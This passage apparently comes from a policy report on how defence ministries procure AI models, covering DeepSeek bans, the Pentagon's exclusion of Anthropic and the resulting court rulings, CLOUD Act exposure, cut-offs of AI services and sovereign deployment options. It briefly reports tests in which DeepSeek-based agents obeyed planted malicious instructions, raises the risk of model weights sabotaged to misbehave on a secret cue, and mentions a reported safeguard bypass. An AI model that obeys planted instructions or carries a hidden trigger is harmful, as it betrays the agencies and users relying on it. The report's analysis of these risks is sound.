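For the last three rows, a ban has to be justified by the model itself, and there is some evidence to support one. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, reported that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from a task. An agency that used such a model to read outsiders' emails would face a worse form of the EchoLeak problem, wherever the model ran. The tests also found that DeepSeek's models repeated the Chinese government's misleading claims more often than the American models did. DeepSeek has since released newer models, so an agency would need to repeat the tests before relying on these results.

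Tests like these could miss a model that someone had sabotaged to misbehave only on a secret cue. A cautious official can reasonably refuse that risk with a developer under a rival government's authority. But nobody has publicly shown that DeepSeek's weights contain such sabotage, and an American model could contain it too. Distrust of the developer justifies more caution with DeepSeek, but this argument is much less certain than the separate one about servers.

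The wording about third-party products is hard to apply in practice. In 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions that Chinese models avoid. An agency could reasonably conclude that the order covers this version. On the broadest reading, the order would also cover an accounting program whose programmers once asked DeepSeek to write a function. An agency could not detect that by inspecting the program, so it would have to rely on what the seller disclosed. Section 1532 is clearer on this point, since it covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek wherever that AI runs, and its ban on use by contractors applies only to their defence work.

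### The demand for "any lawful use"

The Anthropic dispute was about the supplier's power over the customer. Claude Gov's terms had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had accepted those terms, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon then asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet select and attack targets reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "any lawful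 use" a required term in all the department's AI contracts.

A military operation made the talks harder. American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and an Anthropic executive afterwards questioned a contractor about its use of Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic, wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Before the exclusion, Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

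Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Amodei refused, the department would either designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply the government. These threats conflicted, since they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and essential to the department. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

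At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation, also on social media, and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

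Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth signed determinations under sections 3252 and 4713 on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its letter, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and said they were "very close here". The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The California court dates that order to 5 March, but Bot Mutiny's account of the appeal ruling dates it to 6 March.

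### What removal required

The Pentagon ordered every component to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and networks, and from the lists and online markets staff use to buy technology. Contracting officers had to write the ban into current and future contracts. The deadline was the start of September, but by Michael's own account some classified work was still moving off Claude that month.

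Civilian agencies moved faster, with much less preparation. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its USAi platform the same day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked it. The Department of Health and Human Services told employees to work out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives. Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI. Officials who had built their instructions and saved tools around Claude could lose access to the approved product over a weekend.

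Contractors had to find out where they used Claude before they could remove it. It might be in a product they sold, a subcontractor's service or a tool their programmers used. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the government's actions meant for them. Trade associations told the court that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained Anthropic's technology.

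The Acronis order had already exposed this problem. The National Law Review advised contractors to check whether any of their work fell under the order, then make a reasonable inquiry into whether they sold or used the banned products. It noted that the procurement rules left them to guess what counted as prohibited "use". The question is harder for a language model than for backup software, because the model may have written code or text that stays in a product after the company cancels its subscription.

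Civilian agencies lost access to one supplier. According to the California court, they responded with removals and stop-work orders; its account mentions no new standard term for buying AI. Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule covered only the Pentagon's contracts.

### The California judgment

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes had to be filed in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. On 27 August, she ruled against the government on nearly every claim.

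Lin held that section 3252 is about covert sabotage by an adversary. Anthropic had stated its terms openly and negotiated over them for months, and she found no basis for suspecting that it planned to sabotage an update.

The Pentagon had also skipped the steps that Congress requires. Hegseth wrote that no milder measure was available, but neither the file nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed one. Department rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was also negotiating the contract for the Pentagon.

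On free speech, Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Michael had assessed the company's risk level as rising because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the government should have let Anthropic respond before it acted, because nothing in the record showed a real emergency. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic.

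Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude through ordinary procurement, so the judgment protects Anthropic's right to compete for government work but does not oblige any agency to choose it.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The challenge to the section 4713 exclusion went to Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, who refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed the financial risk to one company against court supervision of military procurement during an active conflict.

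On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Rao, read the words "any person" and "otherwise manipulate" broadly. On that reading, a supplier can create a supply chain risk without bad motives if it shapes a product so that it will not do what the customer needs. Anthropic trains Claude to follow principles it chooses, and the court noted that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the overseas operation left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

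Anthropic answered that it had no "kill switch". Katsas accepted that the company could not access a deployed model, but wrote that the Pentagon cannot keep using models "trapped in amber". An agency that wants current technology has to install the supplier's next version, and the supplier decides how to train it. This argument is better than the one about remote shutdown because it fits how isolated networks receive updates.

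The evidence that Claude had failed the government is weaker. The refusals that the California court discusses came from the commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, not from Claude Gov. Outside the negotiations over its terms, Anthropic's government customers had given only positive feedback about Claude's performance.

The majority also excused the lack of advance notice, reasoning that an earlier exchange would have made no difference. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, received a reply, and refused on 3 June to change its mind. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make what he called a "clean break" instead of taking milder measures, and so avoid a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

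Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only deceptive and subversive acts. On her reading, a contractor who openly enforces an agreed restriction is not a supply chain risk. Clearinghouse's summary reverses her position.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Much of the difference comes from the statutes. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, because that law defines risk more narrowly. The courts also reviewed different actions. Lin considered the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from all defence contractors, which made retaliation easier to infer. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

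| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Action under review | Section 3252 designation, the president's order and Hegseth's announcement | Section 4713 exclusion |
| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes: the law concerns covert acts by an adversary | No: shaping the product is enough |
| Late notice to Anthropic | Unlawful, because there was no emergency | Harmless, because Anthropic later had its say |
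| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

The definitions do not explain the disagreement over motive, since both courts considered largely the same events. Michael's assessment mentions both the refused term and the public statements, so each court could find support in it. Lin also had a filing from her own case that is hard to reconcile with the majority's view. In it, the Pentagon said it feared hidden changes to the model whatever its contractual rights. If so, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing on 27 February, which suggests that the contract term was not the whole reason for it.

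### A ministry's needs and a supplier's terms

A defence ministry cannot stop mid-operation to ask a company whether its terms allow the next step. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception. Lin found no other evidence that the company wanted a role in operational decisions, but even an occasional call of that kind could lead to deaths. Elected governments, not companies, answer for military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California judgment gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". An early Lawfare analysis, though highly critical of Hegseth's actions, also accepted that Claude raised some real reliability concerns.

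Anthropic's case starts with the fact that it hid nothing. The Pentagon had accepted terms that included the limits, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. If refusing a term makes a company a security risk, the government can threaten any supplier with exclusion during a negotiation. Henderson pointed out that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice. A company in that position might also keep quiet about its model's weaknesses, which a ministry needs to know about before giving the model a dangerous task.

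These arguments conflict less than they appear to in the litigation. The need for dependable tools is a good reason not to buy Claude, and neither Anthropic nor Lin disputed the Pentagon's right to choose another model. Contractors who build Claude into their own products are a harder case. The Pentagon could have barred Claude, contract by contract, from systems where an interruption would be dangerous. That would have been slower than a general exclusion, as Katsas said, but it would not have affected the contractor whose fuel-tracking program uses Claude to tidy up delivery notes.

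The Pentagon's conduct weakens its claim of urgency. After calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, it required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months and continued to use it. The department can fairly reply that it could not replace a working system immediately. But if it could manage the risk for six months, it probably had time to hear from the company first.

The majority's reasoning could also apply to every other developer of commercial models, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. Such training could count as manipulation if an agency head found that it threatened national security. The same reading would strengthen the legal case against downloaded DeepSeek models, whose developer also chose how they answer. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that had supported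 Anthropic in court, warns that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what could get them excluded.

### The rehearing petition

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either through the same three judges or through the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also objects to the lack of advance notice and argues that the ruling conflicts with the California judgment. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) supports the challenge to the majority's reading and criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a narrower set of threats.

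The court had not announced a decision on the petition by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence without a count of the petitions the court turned down, and full-court rehearings are rare. But the split between the judges and the importance of the question make this petition stronger than most. Until the court acts, the Pentagon's section 4713 exclusion remains in force, and the California judgment bars civilian agencies from citing the president's order as a reason to refuse Claude.

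## Choosing between foreign providers and sovereign systems

The Pentagon could replace Claude with ChatGPT and Grok because several American companies make leading models. Most governments have no such company at home. If Washington restricts their supplier, they can't restore the service by passing a law or winning a case in their own courts. Some are therefore considering a sovereign deployment, in which the hardware, the operators, the governing law and sometimes the model belong to the user's own state. Sellers use the word "sovereign" much more loosely, even for a foreign company's local data centre.

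### Four kinds of dependence

A ministry that sends text to a foreign company's cloud depends on others in four ways. A foreign court or government may be able to make the provider hand over the text. The provider, or the state it answers to, can cut off the service. The provider decides when to replace a model, how to train the next one and which uses to allow. The ministry also relies on others to supply the processors and data centres.

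| Option | Foreign legal access to the text | Power to cut off the service | Updates and permitted uses | Chips and cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign cloud hosted at home | Remains | Remains | The provider decides | The building is at home; the chips and the cloud company are foreign |
| Foreign closed model, air-gapped and run by the ministry | Removed, if no logs leave the site | No remote switch, but the licence and support can end | The maker decides, though it can't watch how the ministry uses the model | The ministry controls the machines but needs foreign chips |
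| Foreign open-weight model on national hardware | Removed | Removed for a copy already downloaded | The ministry can retrain its copy; the maker decides whether to publish another | The same |
| Domestic model on national hardware | Removed | No foreign power, but the domestic company can fail or change hands | National law and the contract decide | The same |

None of the options removes the dependence on chips. The American company NVIDIA designs most of the processors for large models, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Even France's classified military supercomputer, Asgard, came from a partnership between the French company Orange and the American manufacturer HPE. A cloud company can close an account in minutes, but a chip embargo works slowly because processors that a ministry already owns keep running for years.

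France has also tried an arrangement between the first two rows. S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, runs a cloud on Google's software, and Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, runs one on Microsoft's. The American company supplies the software but is not supposed to have access to customers' data. This considerably reduces foreign authorities' legal access to the data, but the software updates still come from the United States.

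### The US CLOUD Act

Storing data in a domestic data centre does not block American orders, because the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (CLOUD Act), which Congress passed in March 2018, lets them reach data held abroad. In 2016, an appeals court had ruled that Microsoft did not have to give investigators in a drugs case information stored on a server in Ireland. Many other courts disagreed, and the case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress settled the question by passing the Act, according to the US Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019).

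The new rule, in the US Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, covers any customer data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is stored inside or outside the United States. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (Swire, 2020) explains that control replaced location as the deciding factor. If Microsoft's American headquarters can retrieve a file stored in Paris, the company cannot use the file's location as a defence against disclosing it.

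The rule binds companies that offer communications services or that offer computer storage and processing to the public. A company that hosts a chatbot for customers probably belongs to the second group. An American court must also have jurisdiction over the company, which is easiest to establish if the company is located in the United States. The Act did not extend that jurisdiction to more companies, but a European provider with a large American business may already be subject to it.

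The Act does not let American officials browse a foreign customer's files. The US Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* sets different requirements for different kinds of information:

| What the authorities want | What they generally need |
|---|---|
| The contents of messages and files | A warrant from a judge who finds probable cause that they contain evidence of a specific crime |
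| Other account records | A court order based on specific facts that make the records relevant to a criminal investigation |
| Basic details, such as names, login times and payment method | A subpoena |
| Preservation of existing data for 90 days, renewable once for another 90 | A request to the provider |

The statute also allows the government to obtain some stored contents with a subpoena or lesser court order if it notifies the customer, though it can delay the notice. However, American prosecutors have generally used warrants for contents since an appeals court ruling in 2010.

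A provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow an order for contents because it conflicts with foreign law, but the statutory route is limited. The provider must file within 14 days and reasonably believe that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, and that disclosure would risk breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". A government qualifies only if it has a CLOUD Act agreement in force with the United States and gives providers similar rights to object. Britain has had an agreement in force since 2022 and Australia since 2024.

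Even then, the challenge succeeds only if the judge finds that disclosure would break the foreign law and that upholding the challenge would serve the interests of justice. The judge weighs the American investigation against the other country's interests, the penalties the provider would face and the chance of getting the evidence another way. Until the judge decides, the provider must preserve the data but usually doesn't have to produce it.

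Only the provider can file this motion, so a ministry depends on its supplier's willingness to file it. A provider may also tell a qualifying government that an order exists for the contents of an account held by one of its nationals or residents, even if a court has otherwise forbidden the provider to reveal the order. Without an agreement, providers can still ask a court to weigh the conflict under older principles, as the legal blog Inside Privacy notes. Since 2017, the Justice Department has also advised prosecutors to seek an organisation's data from the organisation itself when practical.

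US authorities are more likely to seek a foreign defence ministry's fuel plans through intelligence collection than through a warrant in a criminal case. The CLOUD Act does not govern intelligence collection, but an older law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, lets US intelligence agencies obtain communications from American providers under the supervision of a court that sits in secret. A ministry that asks its supplier only about the CLOUD Act therefore overlooks the more important law.

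Other countries also claim a right to data held abroad. The US Department of Justice lists France, Britain, Spain, Australia and Brazil among them. The department has an interest in making American powers look ordinary, but the point is sound. A German ministry that moved from Microsoft to a French provider would exchange exposure to American orders for exposure to French ones. It might well prefer that, since Germany and France are both subject to EU law.

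### Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate

On 10 June 2025, two Microsoft executives testified before a French Senate inquiry into public procurement and digital sovereignty. ActuIA identifies them as Anton Carniaux, the French subsidiary's legal director, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector. The senators asked about data that Microsoft handles through UGAP, which heise online's *Not sovereign* describes as a central purchasing body whose customers include schools and town halls.

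The inquiry's rapporteur asked Carniaux whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never reach American authorities without France's explicit agreement. PPC Land reports that he could not, even for data in European data centres. Carniaux added that such a transfer had never happened, but told the senators that Microsoft would have to hand over data if a valid order compelled it to.

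Carniaux described the law accurately, though newspapers treated his answer as a confession. A representative of any company under American jurisdiction would have had to give the same answer. His testimony settles what such a company can promise when it offers European hosting. It is not evidence that Microsoft has given the American government any French public data, and the questions concerned civilian purchasing, not military networks.

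### Cut-offs that happened and cut-offs that governments fear

The clearest cut-off of AI models began on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a US export control directive barring every foreign national from its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

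Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night, including Americans, three days after releasing Fable 5. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that the company could not practically apply a nationality rule to a cloud service that all its customers share.

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but said the letter gave no details. It obeyed the directive although it disagreed with it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that the company's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Some "trusted" American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in late June (techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored global access on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

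For 19 days, allied ministries could not use those two models, although they had done nothing to provoke the order. The practical damage was probably small, because few organisations can have depended on a model three days old, and customers could go back to an older one. But the episode showed that the US government could withdraw a commercial model worldwide in one evening. An air-gapped copy run by an allied ministry would have kept working, but the directive might still have made its use unlawful or stopped the supplier from repairing the system.

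Suppliers also cut off customers on their own initiative. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that the unit stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft acted under its own terms, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Even if the decision was right, a foreign company made it, and a ministry elsewhere could lose a service over a use its own parliament had allowed.

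#### The International Criminal Court prosecutor's email

The most frequently cited case, and also the most disputed, is that of Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. President Trump authorised sanctions against him on 6 February 2025. According to *Life under sanctions*, the Associated Press reported in May that Khan had since lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

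Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ended or suspended its services to the International Criminal Court (heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*). In that denial, which concerned the court as an institution, he did not explain who had disconnected one man.

Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, went further on 10 February 2026, when he told British MPs that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to disconnect Khan (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The MP Martin Wrigley put it to him that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanctions and that Khan was cut off. Milward replied "We did", then repeated that the court controls its own users' accounts.

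Microsoft later apologised to the committee and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, a summary of a report in The Register. Microsoft now says it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection and never suspended services to the court as a whole. This leaves unclear who closed the account and how much choice the court had.

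In both versions of events, an American sanction caused an official of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in the Netherlands to lose an email account. The ICC evidently considered the risk serious, because in October 2025 it decided to replace Microsoft's office software with Open Desk, a European alternative. Benjamin Thorne, a specialist in international criminal law, warned in the University of Reading's *ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech* (2025) that the court's evidence platform might remain vulnerable.

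#### Fears of a wider shutdown

The larger fear is that the US government will order a company to stop serving an allied government altogether. There is no public record of such an order. British MPs raised the possibility with Milward a month after President Trump threatened tariffs on NATO allies over Greenland. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked who could say that the White House would not suspend cloud services next.

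Milward answered that technology is one of America's greatest exports, so cutting off an ally would hurt the United States too. That is a fair reason to think a general shutdown is unlikely, but the United States has imposed tariffs on allies even though they also hurt American companies. He also offered contractual promises to defend government customers in American courts, and Azure Local, a product that can temporarily run some workloads offline. A lawsuit may eventually restore a service, but it would have done little for anyone on the evening of 12 June, when Anthropic had only hours to comply.

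### What governments have bought or built

France has gone furthest towards a sovereign system among the governments considered here. Its armed forces ministry gave the Paris company Mistral AI a three-year framework agreement, notified on 16 December 2025, as Army Recognition reported. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the agreement. The armed forces and affiliated bodies, such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service, can use Mistral's models, software and services. The products are to run on France's own infrastructure, according to Marchandon (2026) in *France’s armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*.

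The framework agreement lets these bodies place orders, but it does not mean that every French officer has access to a chatbot. It grew out of a looser protocol that the French Ministry of the Armed Forces announced in March 2025. According to Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026), the two sides were also working on robotics and embedded systems by April 2026.

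The French civil service has been more tentative. Its digital directorate arranged to test Mistral's proprietary models in several products until June 2026, and the Ministry of the Economy joined the trial under the *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025).

Germany and NATO have both chosen an American supplier's cloud that runs disconnected from outside networks. In May 2025, BWI, which runs the German armed forces' computer systems, chose Google's air-gapped cloud, with two physically separate installations due by the end of 2027. The planned uses go beyond chatbots and include SAP's business software. NATO's communications agency signed a contract for the same Google product in November 2025, for a training and analysis centre in Poland. Buying the cloud doesn't settle whether soldiers may use Google's Gemini models on it, or for which documents.

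Britain is spreading smaller sums across several approaches. It has a £1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan, which SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* examines. On 2 December 2026 the government awarded the first two contracts in a £180 million research procurement programme. Arondite, a British defence company, will receive £3.1 million to let the armed forces change AI models without replacing the systems around them. Doubleword will receive £2 million to provide 18 months' government access to open-weight models on British infrastructure, with the aim of halving the cost of their output. These details come from Military Technologies' *First Sovereign AI procurement contracts go to Arondite and Doubleword* (2026), which an AI system drafted.

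Switzerland has built a public model, Apertus. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, and published its weights, training data and methods, so a ministry can inspect it more thoroughly than a closed model. But Apertus is much smaller than today's leading models, and it was released without a contract to run it on classified military networks.

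In Asia, the June directive sped up plans that were already under way. On 16 July 2026, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, promised a cybersecurity model by the end of the year (Park, 2026, *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*). The government intends to train existing Korean models on security data, which is far cheaper than building new ones. Analysts told Park that South Korea would have to close gaps in software, computing capacity and large-scale training before it could build a rival to the world's best models.

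Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported on 9 November that the Indian government might ask defence and aerospace organisations to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems.

| Buyer or builder | System | Where it runs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| French armed forces ministry | Mistral's models and services | French infrastructure | Three-year framework from December 2025 |
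| German armed forces | Google's air-gapped cloud | Two isolated sites | Contract signed in 2025; both sites due by the end of 2027 |
| NATO | Google's air-gapped cloud | A centre in Poland | Contract signed in November 2025 |
| British government | Open-weight models through Doubleword | British infrastructure | 18-month contract awarded in December 2026 |
| Swiss public institutions | Apertus | Any suitable computer | Released in September 2025 |
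| South Korean government | A cybersecurity model based on Korean models | Not yet built when announced | Promised in July 2026 for the end of the year |

Sweden's mix of Copilot and a domestic gateway is probably more typical than any of these.

### How far behind are the models a state can keep?

A state that insists on holding the weights must usually accept a somewhat weaker model, because the best models are closed. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka measured the gap from benchmark scores on 3 December. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

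European governments could also consider Mistral's Large 4, a trillion-parameter model. Mistral released the model's weights in late October 2026, so a ministry outside France could run it without sending text to Paris or adopting a Chinese or American model.

How much a lag of months affects quality depends on the task, and for drafting it matters little. Copilot already helped British civil servants with emails and summaries in 2024. A model six months behind the leaders in December 2026 is roughly equal to the leaders of June 2026, which is good enough for most letters to a fuel contractor.

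Models translate widely spoken languages about equally well, but general benchmarks are a poor guide to how well they translate Estonian or Romansh. A model that is six months behind in coding might still be the better translator, so a ministry should have its translators compare the models in a blind test on its own documents.

Analysis suffers more, since a long task gives a small weakness many chances to do damage. Suppose a better model completes each step correctly 98% of the time and a weaker one 96%. On a single step the difference is hard to notice. If a report takes ten steps, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chances of a fully correct result are

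0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% and 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66%.

On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, according to *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026). Ergo failed more than twice as often, but at a tenth of the cost. A six-month lag is even more harmful in cyber defence, because an attacker can use the newest model against a defender who has an older one.

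Published gaps also ignore the time it takes to approve a model. For staff on a classified network, the lag that matters is

total lag = the model's gap behind the leaders + the delay before staff can use it.

American intelligence agencies waited eight months for GPT-4o. If a foreign ministry waited as long for a closed model but could test and install an open one in two months, the total lag would be eight months for Ergo, which is closed, and five for Kimi, which is open. These delays are partly assumed, and a ministry may take just as long to approve an open model. But a ministry that compares only benchmark scores could pay for a closed model's lead and then lose it while waiting for approval.

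### Home control or better models?

The events of 2026 strengthened the case for sovereign systems. The June directive demonstrated a power that people had previously only debated. The Anthropic dispute showed that a supplier's terms may not determine what happens even between an American company and its own government. A ministry in another country would have less influence over either of them. If it runs a downloaded model on its own servers, it can choose when to update, keep an old version for as long as it likes, and verify that no text leaves the building.

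The difficulty of finding skilled staff is a better argument against a sovereign system than the cost of the servers. A mid-sized ministry can afford several servers, and 10,000 staff need about five, based on the memory calculation for isolated networks. An employee works about 1,600 of the 8,760 hours in a year after holidays and training, so staffing one post day and night takes between five and six people. A ministry that wants one operator and one security analyst on duty at all times needs 11 people, all with clearances, and has to keep them when private companies pay more.

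A large cloud company spreads the cost of security over thousands of customers. A small team running a sovereign system may leave a serious flaw unpatched for weeks, and a foreign intelligence service is more likely to exploit that flaw than an ally is to misuse a warrant. National control can therefore reduce dependence on foreign providers while making a leak more likely. National ownership doesn't by itself make hardware secure, though supporters sometimes write as if it did.

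In *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026), the World Economic Forum argues that managing the risks of dependence works better than building every layer at home. Milward similarly told the MPs that countries gain more by adopting AI quickly than by copying expensive infrastructure. He works for a company that sells the infrastructure, but few mid-sized states could train a leading model at a price they would accept.

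The argument against building everything is convincing, but it does not justify relying on one foreign cloud for everything, since running a downloaded model is much easier than training one. Britain's contract with Arondite points to a sensible middle course. If a ministry can change models without rebuilding its software, losing access to one temporarily lowers the quality of its work instead of stopping it. However, the replacement has to be one that the same event would not cut off. A second American cloud service would have helped customers who lost Fable 5, but not if the directive had covered every American company. A model already stored on the ministry's own machines would help in both cases.

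### A worked choice for a mid-sized defence ministry

A hypothetical European ministry has 10,000 office staff, 2,000 of whom also use a Secret network. Its country belongs to NATO and has neither a leading AI company nor a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. The ministry can hire about a dozen specialists to run AI systems. No single option suits all the information it handles.

| Type of information | First choice | If that fails or is too weak |
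|---|---|---|
| Published material and routine drafts | A foreign commercial model under a business contract | A model from another supplier, or the ministry's own |
| Personnel files, contracts and logistics | An open-weight model on national hardware | A foreign cloud hosted at home, for approved tasks with the sensitive details removed |
| National Secret material | An open-weight model on the Secret network | An air-gapped foreign model that the ministry's own staff run |
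| NATO Secret material | A system that NATO has approved | Work without a model |
| Plans for a serious dispute with an ally | A separate isolated machine for a few named people | Work without a model |

For work with published material, the ministry should buy the strongest service it can afford, because disclosure would do little harm and losing access would be an inconvenience. The same applies to searching public software for weaknesses, because the code is already public and a gap of six or seven months matters for that work. The results need more protection once they reveal which of the ministry's own systems are vulnerable.

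The supply officer's fuel memos belong in the second row because of what they could reveal together. A local model can summarise them well enough, and for material in this row the ministry loses very little quality by keeping control of the whole collection.

The ministry must also choose which open model to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best scores, but many NATO governments would distrust a Chinese model even on an isolated machine, for the reasons behind the DeepSeek bans. The ministry could reasonably test Mistral Large 4 and Ergo on its own documents and choose the better one. Ergo's American origin matters less than it would for a cloud service, because Amazon can't recall a downloaded copy. A lawyer still needs to review the licence.

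On the Secret network, the ministry should start with the same open model, so that its small team has only one system to learn. If analysts find that the model fails at work they need, the ministry could add an air-gapped closed model, provided that its own cleared staff administer the machines and the contract lets it keep using the installed version after a dispute. The ministry would have to judge whether the better analysis justifies the work of patching a second system.

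The ministry would need eight servers: five for the office network, one for the Secret network and a spare for each network. Buying them would cost a few million dollars. The dozen specialists are just enough to cover two posts around the clock. They could not also train a national model, so the ministry should leave that to universities or to a joint project with its neighbours.

Once a year, the ministry should switch off its services from foreign providers for a working day without warning most staff. If the supply officer can't send a fuel order that day, the ministry has found a dependence that did not appear in its contracts.

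## What staff are told, how use is monitored and what to do after a mistake

Once a ministry has chosen its systems, it has to tell staff what they may type into each one. Defence organisations in Britain, New Zealand and the United States have published their instructions, which differ widely, even between two New Zealand bodies that share a computer network.

### Britain's ban on entering "MOD information"

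The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 740 Acceptable Use Policy*, updated on 22 December 2025, applies to anyone who uses the ministry's devices, networks or wifi. For work, staff may use only the generative AI tools that the ministry provides or authorises. They must keep "MOD information" out of public chatbots and search engines and off their personal devices.

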